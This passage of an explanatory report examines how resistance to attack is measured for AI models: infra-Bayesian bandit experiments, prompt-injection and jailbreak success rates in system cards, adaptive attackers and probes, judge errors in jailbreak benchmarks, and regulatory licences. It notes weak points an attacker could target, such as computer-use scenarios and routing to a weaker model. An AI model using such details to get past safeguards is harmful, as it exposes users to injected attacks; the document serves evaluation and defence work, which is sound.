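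The simplex matters for attacks because it represents every way of dividing 100% among a list of attack classes. A developer with a short list of filters can avoid the difficulty by using Exp3, an older algorithm that in that case achieves regret proportional to √T in polynomial time. The hardness results matter when the defence has many adjustable settings and the developer wants to search all their combinations.

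### Smoothed adversaries

Another way to limit the adversary is to stop it from concentrating on a few inputs. A smoothed adversary can choose any distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base distribution. With the test profile as the base and σ = 0.1, no attack class can exceed ten times its tested share. This is the same ratio cap that gave a limit of about 0.01 in the running example. The distributions it can choose form a credal set, so a smoothed adversary is a special case of the adversary in a robust bandit.

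According to Kosoy and Pathak, earlier researchers showed that this restriction makes online learning as easy as learning from independent data. It also allows efficient algorithms, given a subroutine that finds the best hypothesis for any set of data. Unlike in robust bandits, the learner knows the credal set from the start, and regret is relative to the best hypothesis in hindsight, which is a harder standard than the guaranteed value V*.

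For attacks on AI systems, the assumption is often too generous to the defender. If a wording has a probability of one in a billion under the base distribution, a smoothed adversary with σ = 0.1 can use it with a probability of at most ten in a billion. A real attacker who finds that it works can send it every time. The assumption is more plausible if the defender adds noise to the inputs, because attackers then can't control exactly what reaches the system.

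### Experiments with a trapped arm

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they call the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple problems of this kind. When given a single distribution instead of a credal set, the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test environments.

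Their main experiment has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm is also a trap that occasionally costs 1,000. In a "safe" world there is no trap. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents start with a prior of either 99% or 1%. These are the results for agents that always choose the arm with the highest estimated value:

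| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Regret here is measured against an agent that knows the true world, not against a guaranteed value. The figures fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. Each pull of the trapped arm then adds 9.6 to regret on average, and each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 in mostly safe worlds therefore means it chose the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. It avoided every catastrophe but never learned that the better arm was safe. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge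 this drawback, and that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to time.

The large difference in risky worlds comes from a very bad prior. With these losses, the lower-paying arm is the better choice once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%, so a Bayesian who started at 50% would also have been cautious. The result supports infra-Bayesianism only where the developer has no good reason to prefer a prior of 50% to one of 1%.

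In a simpler experiment, the agent knows only that arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism may change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of the two probabilities, and some of these picked arm 1. They point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have picked arm 2.

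Another test, a version of Newcomb's problem, used an opponent that reads the agent's policy to predict its choice. The agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains $1. The closed box contains $10 if the opponent predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the opponent is right more than 55% of the time, an agent does better on average by taking only the closed box, and the infra-Bayesian agent did so. It already knew the payoffs and the opponent's accuracy, so this tested its decision rule and not its ability to learn.

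### Pessimism, traps and missing regularities

Kosoy argues that an agent that assumes the worst can still act, even though almost any action could end in disaster, because it assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. If one of its hypotheses puts a low limit on the chance of disaster and the limit holds, the agent can learn this and act accordingly. The pessimism is also realistic against an opponent whose gain is the agent's loss. But the trap experiment shows that an agent can remain pessimistic about something harmless for a long time if the evidence that it is harmless is slow to arrive or dangerous to collect.

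The guaranteed value may also be too low to be useful. If the only true hypothesis on the list leaves almost everything open, V* is close to the worst possible reward, and even a poor learner has low regret. Appel and Kosoy note that the guarantee is a lower bound, and that the agent will do better if nobody is working against it. A longer list of hypotheses can also help, because several may be true at once. A regret bound that covers the whole list applies to each true hypothesis, so the learner's best guarantee comes from the one with the highest value.

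Regret bounds also assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. Kosoy said on AXRP that guarantees in learning theory usually require a reversible environment, and infra-Bayesianism doesn't remove this requirement. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm discounts bad outcomes it has not experienced, which makes learning efficient but is dangerous if the first bad outcome is fatal. By contrast, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented disasters, but only if its list of hypotheses includes a complete and correct theory of the environment.

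Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but still requires the true regularities to be on the list. A regularity, such as how often a filter stops each attack, is easier to get right than a whole opponent. But sceptics suspect that in practice an agent would need regularities almost as detailed as a full description of the world. Attackers can also break regularities on purpose. If every hypothesis on the list assumes that all attacks are a or b, a new technique c makes them all false, and the regret bound no longer applies. Regularities that attackers can't change, such as the distribution of noise that the defender adds, are safer to rely on.

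## How developers and regulators state resistance to attack today

Most of the claims that AI developers published in 2026 about resistance to attack were attack success rates. These describe past tests and set no limit on how often future attacks will succeed, so they are not frequentist, Bayesian or imprecise-probability guarantees.

The narrowest claims concern one known attack. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back its Claude Fable 5 model with a new classifier, a program that screens for misuse. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the claim that the classifier blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". Testers could disprove this by running the technique many times and finding that more than 1% of tries get through. But the claim sets no limit for other techniques, or for an attacker who keeps trying.

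### Rates in a system card

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a new model and its tests. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives success rates for prompt injection by several kinds of attacker. One set of rates comes from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. The benchmark uses 1,804 competition entries that worked well across different models, covering 37 scenarios in which a successful attack does irreversible harm, such as leaking private data. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success after one try, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen.

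The 0.1% comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. If these runs were independent random draws from the attacks people will use, the Clopper–Pearson method would give a 95% upper bound of 0.15% per attempt. But Gray Swan picked the attacks for their strength, which makes the test harder than a random draw. However, Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions didn't target, because contestants often tailor attacks to their targets, and targeted models usually do worse. The figure therefore applies only to attackers who reuse attacks developed against other models. A rerun of the benchmark could refute it, but a new attack tailored to Fable 5.1 couldn't, because the claim doesn't cover such attacks.

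The figure also depends on the mix of scenarios. After fifteen tries, attackers had a 4.1% chance of success when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. An attacker who can choose the scenario would target the model when it operates a computer, where the risk is four times the reported average.

Gray Swan also has a program called Shade, which learns to improve its attacks and gets 200 tries in each of 40 coding scenarios. In the September card, Anthropic reports results for the existing version and for a stronger one, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of tries that succeeded when the models could reason before answering. The last column shows the results with "probes" added, a safeguard that inspects what the model's tools return before the model acts on it.

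| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looks much safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and much less safe against the stronger one. A confidence interval does not show that the ranking depends on the attacker. If the 8,000 tries against Fable 5.1 were independent, the 95% interval for the earlier attacker's success rate would run from 8.6% to 9.9%. This interval describes how much the result might vary if the same attacker tried again, but the stronger attacker succeeded six times as often.

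Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive toward attackers because Shade trains on the test scenarios and gets many tries, while real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection if they keep trying. But the test is easier on the models in one way, because Gray Swan trained the earlier Shade against older Claude models and ran it unchanged against the new ones. An attacker who trains against Fable 5.1 itself might do better. Neither version gives an upper limit on the success rate of adaptive attackers. Anthropic has adopted the stronger version as its main coding benchmark, although every model in the table scores worse on it.

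The success rate also depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per scenario. With the probes on, the stronger Shade succeeded in 12.80% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. If a single success does irreversible harm, the second figure is the relevant one.

In the table, "Fable 5.1" refers to a system with more than one model. A classifier sent about 64% of the stronger Shade's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The zero-failure formula would give a bound of about 0.1%, but only for requests that the classifier leaves to Fable 5.1, and an attacker may prefer to be sent to the weaker model.

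Even when the reported attack success rate is 0%, the true rate may be higher. In a test of 110 web-browsing scenarios with ten tries each, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the strongest safeguards on. If all 1,100 tries were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.27%. The bound would rise to 2.7% if the ten tries in a scenario always had the same result, because there would be only 110 independent tests. Neither bound covers attacks designed to beat these safeguards, since the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

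Other developers also use several measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks spread over several turns of a conversation, and prompt injection.

### Claims without a number

Some of the most consequential claims give no rate. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", which allow the company to offer it to everyone. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access. The word "strong" doesn't specify an attacker or a result that would show it to be false. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 claims that the model's behaviour in longer conversations was in line with that of Opus 4.8. Testers can check this comparison, but it would also be true if both models were equally weak.

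Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also decides whether each new model has crossed a threshold of risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on biological threats without making clear "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the biology threshold and thinks most such decisions are good, but outsiders can't tell what evidence would have changed the decision. The engineers at Sizewell B, by contrast, had a specific figure, 1 in 10,000, though they disagreed about whether their evidence supported it.

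Some of the biology evidence is expert judgement. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of 16 in another, thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model.

These numbers measure how much people think the model helped, not the probability of an attack. To turn them into a probability, an analyst would have to ask experts how many people would attempt an attack, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how often the rest would succeed. Multiplying the answers would give a Bayesian credence that developers and regulators could compare with a limit. The calculation would also revive the dispute over the DHS bioterrorism assessment, because one input is an expert's estimate of what attackers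 will choose to do.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

When developers publish attack success rates, readers tend to compare them. Chouldechova and colleagues liken many such comparisons to a medical trial that measures two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one, so that the new treatment could look better even if it had no effect.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the procedure matters by running eight attack methods on three small open-weight models, with the same 50 harmful requests each time. One judge counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which gave one method 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), the highest rate of the eight. A second judge, an AI model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was, counted 4 successes in 150 (2.7%) for the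 same method, the lowest rate of the eight. Nguyen and colleagues also read one model's responses, one for each request, and found that 31 of the 50 only restated the request in English.

If the 150 cases were independent, the 95% intervals would run from about 91% to 99% for the first judge and from about 1% to 7% for the second. Each interval can be right about what its judge counts, but a reader who saw only one would think the danger is known more precisely than it is.

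The number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two attack methods. On one model, the first method had a success rate of 32% and the second 64%. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed both methods at most five responses per request, which gave the first more chances than before and the second fewer, and the rates became 66% and 16%. They don't attribute the whole reversal to the number of responses, because they had also reduced the number of parallel searches in the second method. They didn't repeat the full experiment and make no claim of statistical significance. A formula like SABER's can convert a rate from one number of independent tries to another but can't correct for a different judge.

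Judges can make different mistakes on different systems. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes detected) × α + (share of failures wrongly counted as successes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge might detect 76% of successful attacks and wrongly count 16% of failed ones as successes, so the expected measured rate is 46%. On the second, the judge might detect 90% of successful attacks and wrongly count 30% of failed ones, so the expected measured rate is 60%. The second system would then look less safe, although the two are equally safe.

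False alarms matter even more when real successes are rare, as they should be in a system that deserves a guarantee. Suppose 1 in 1,000 attacks succeeds and the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. The measured success rate will be about 1.1%, roughly eleven times too high, and more tests will only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Developers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues want them to report those rates separately for each system and attack method.

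The requests in a test set may not be harmful. One published set includes ten requests about political activities, and its creators reported success rates above 80% for some models in this category. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly acceptable for two.

Intervals also leave out errors from simple mistakes in the set-up. Gray Swan discovered that some results in Anthropic's earlier system cards were labelled "without thinking" even though the models could reason before answering. A change in a default setting had caused the error.

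### Licences for providers who know more than the regulator

A regulator that has chosen a measure must still enforce it against companies that know their systems better than it does and can choose what to submit. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask which rules a regulator can enforce through incentives alone. In their model, a provider knows how its system tends to perform in the regulator's tests, while the regulator sees only the results. To enter the market, the provider pays a fee and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the provider may earn for each possible test result, up to a cap.

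The menu works perfectly if it meets two conditions. A provider that breaks the rule can't expect to recover its fee with any licence, so it stays out. A provider that complies can expect to earn more than the fee with at least one licence, so it enters.

The running example of 3,000 attacks can be turned into a simple licence. Suppose a provider pays a £1 million fee to take the test, and may earn £20 million if all 3,000 attacks fail and nothing otherwise. A system with a risk of 0.000998 has a 5% chance of passing, so its provider expects to earn £1 million, which only covers the fee. Providers of riskier systems expect a loss. With a risk of 0.0005, the chance of passing is 22% and the expected earnings are about £4.5 million before the fee. The fee also discourages providers from repeating the test until they pass by luck. A provider whose system has a risk of 0.000998 needs 20 attempts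 on average to pass once, and the fees would use up the whole £20 million.

This is an ordinary frequentist test with financial stakes. The licence works because the test's 5% chance of wrongly passing a system equals the fee divided by the cap. Singh and colleagues also build licences from sequential bets like those behind e-values, in which a provider's permitted earnings grow as favourable evidence accumulates.

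Their main theorem is that a perfect menu exists if and only if the evidence distributions that break the rule form a credal set. The set here describes systems the regulator wants to keep out, not attackers the defender might face. It must be convex, so any random mixture of two non-compliant systems must also count as non-compliant.

To see why, suppose a provider switches at random between two systems that both break the rule. For any piece of evidence, the expected earnings from a licence are the average of what the two systems would earn, so a licence that is profitable for the mixture must be profitable for at least one of them. If the rule counts the mixture as compliant, the regulator therefore has to admit a non-compliant system or turn away a compliant provider. Conversely, if the non-compliant providers form a closed convex set, a flat boundary can always separate a compliant provider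 from them, and that boundary can be turned into a licence that is profitable for that provider and for none of the non-compliant ones.

A limit on the average risk passes this test, but a checklist usually doesn't. Suppose a rule requires each of two attack techniques to succeed less than 8% of the time. In the earlier example of two filters, defence A breaks the rule because attack b succeeds 20% of the time, and defence B breaks it because attack a succeeds 10% of the time. The 30–70 mix of the two defences holds both attacks to 7.3%, so it meets the rule.

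Singh and colleagues regard such mixing as evasion by a provider who hasn't improved either model. In a simulation, they prohibit three distributions of evidence, and a provider mixes all three equally. A regulator who tests the results against each prohibited distribution separately grants a licence, but one who also tests against every mixture refuses it. Singh and colleagues note that a regulator can always prohibit the mixtures too, but that doing so excludes some providers who comply with the original rule.

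That drawback may be serious when the rule concerns attacks, because random mixing is a defence against attackers who study the system. A regulator who prohibits mixtures would also reject the only one of the three options that meets the 8% limit. The impossibility applies only to licences that depend on a single draw of evidence. With thousands of independent results, a regulator could estimate each technique's success rate separately and distinguish the mix from A and B.

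A regulator could use the theorem to check a draft rule by asking whether two systems that each fail it could pass when mixed. If they could, one remedy is to replace the checklist with a limit on a weighted average, as Singh and colleagues suggest for rules about the worst-served group. For attacks, however, the weights are an assumed attack distribution, so the rule that is easiest to enforce does not account for adaptive attackers.

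The scheme also assumes that providers know their own risk and care only about expected earnings. In the example above, a provider with a risk of 0.0009 complies and would earn £1.3 million on average for a fee of £1 million, but it has a 93% chance of losing the fee, so a cautious company would probably stay out. Singh and colleagues tested their licences on image classifiers and simulated fairness data, so their experiments don't show how the licences would work for resistance to attack.

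### One number or several

Regulators have good reasons to want a single number. They can write it into a rule, compare it across companies and check whether a system exceeds it. A licence scheme needs a definite line between compliant and non-compliant systems, and Mowshowitz's complaint about thresholds is that nobody has publicly set one.

A single number doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of attacker. With the probes on, the earlier Shade succeeded on 2.05% of its tries against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks, and the stronger one succeeded on 12.80%. If a regulator set a limit of 5% per try, the system would pass with the first attacker and fail with the second. Nguyen and colleagues warn that combining factors into one indicator can obscure how much each contributed. They recommend reporting the severity of the harm, the cost of the attack and other measures separately,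 along with a curve showing how success grows with the number of tries.

Reporting a range of results for named attackers is more candid, but it lets the developer argue about which end counts. Anthropic describes the stronger Shade as a "highly permissive threat model" that doesn't reflect the attackers the company expects. That may be true, but it depends on how many tries real attackers get and how much they know about their targets, and the test can't establish either. A developer can also narrow the range by leaving out the attackers it finds hardest to stop.

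Regulators could get much of the benefit of both by fixing the attacker, the number of tries and the judge before the tests, then applying a limit to the result. Companies would know what they had to achieve, and the assumptions would be public. The chosen attacker would soon be out of date, though, as the move from one version of Shade to the next shows. The rule would therefore also have to specify who updates the attacker, how often, and whether a system that passed against the old one must be retested.
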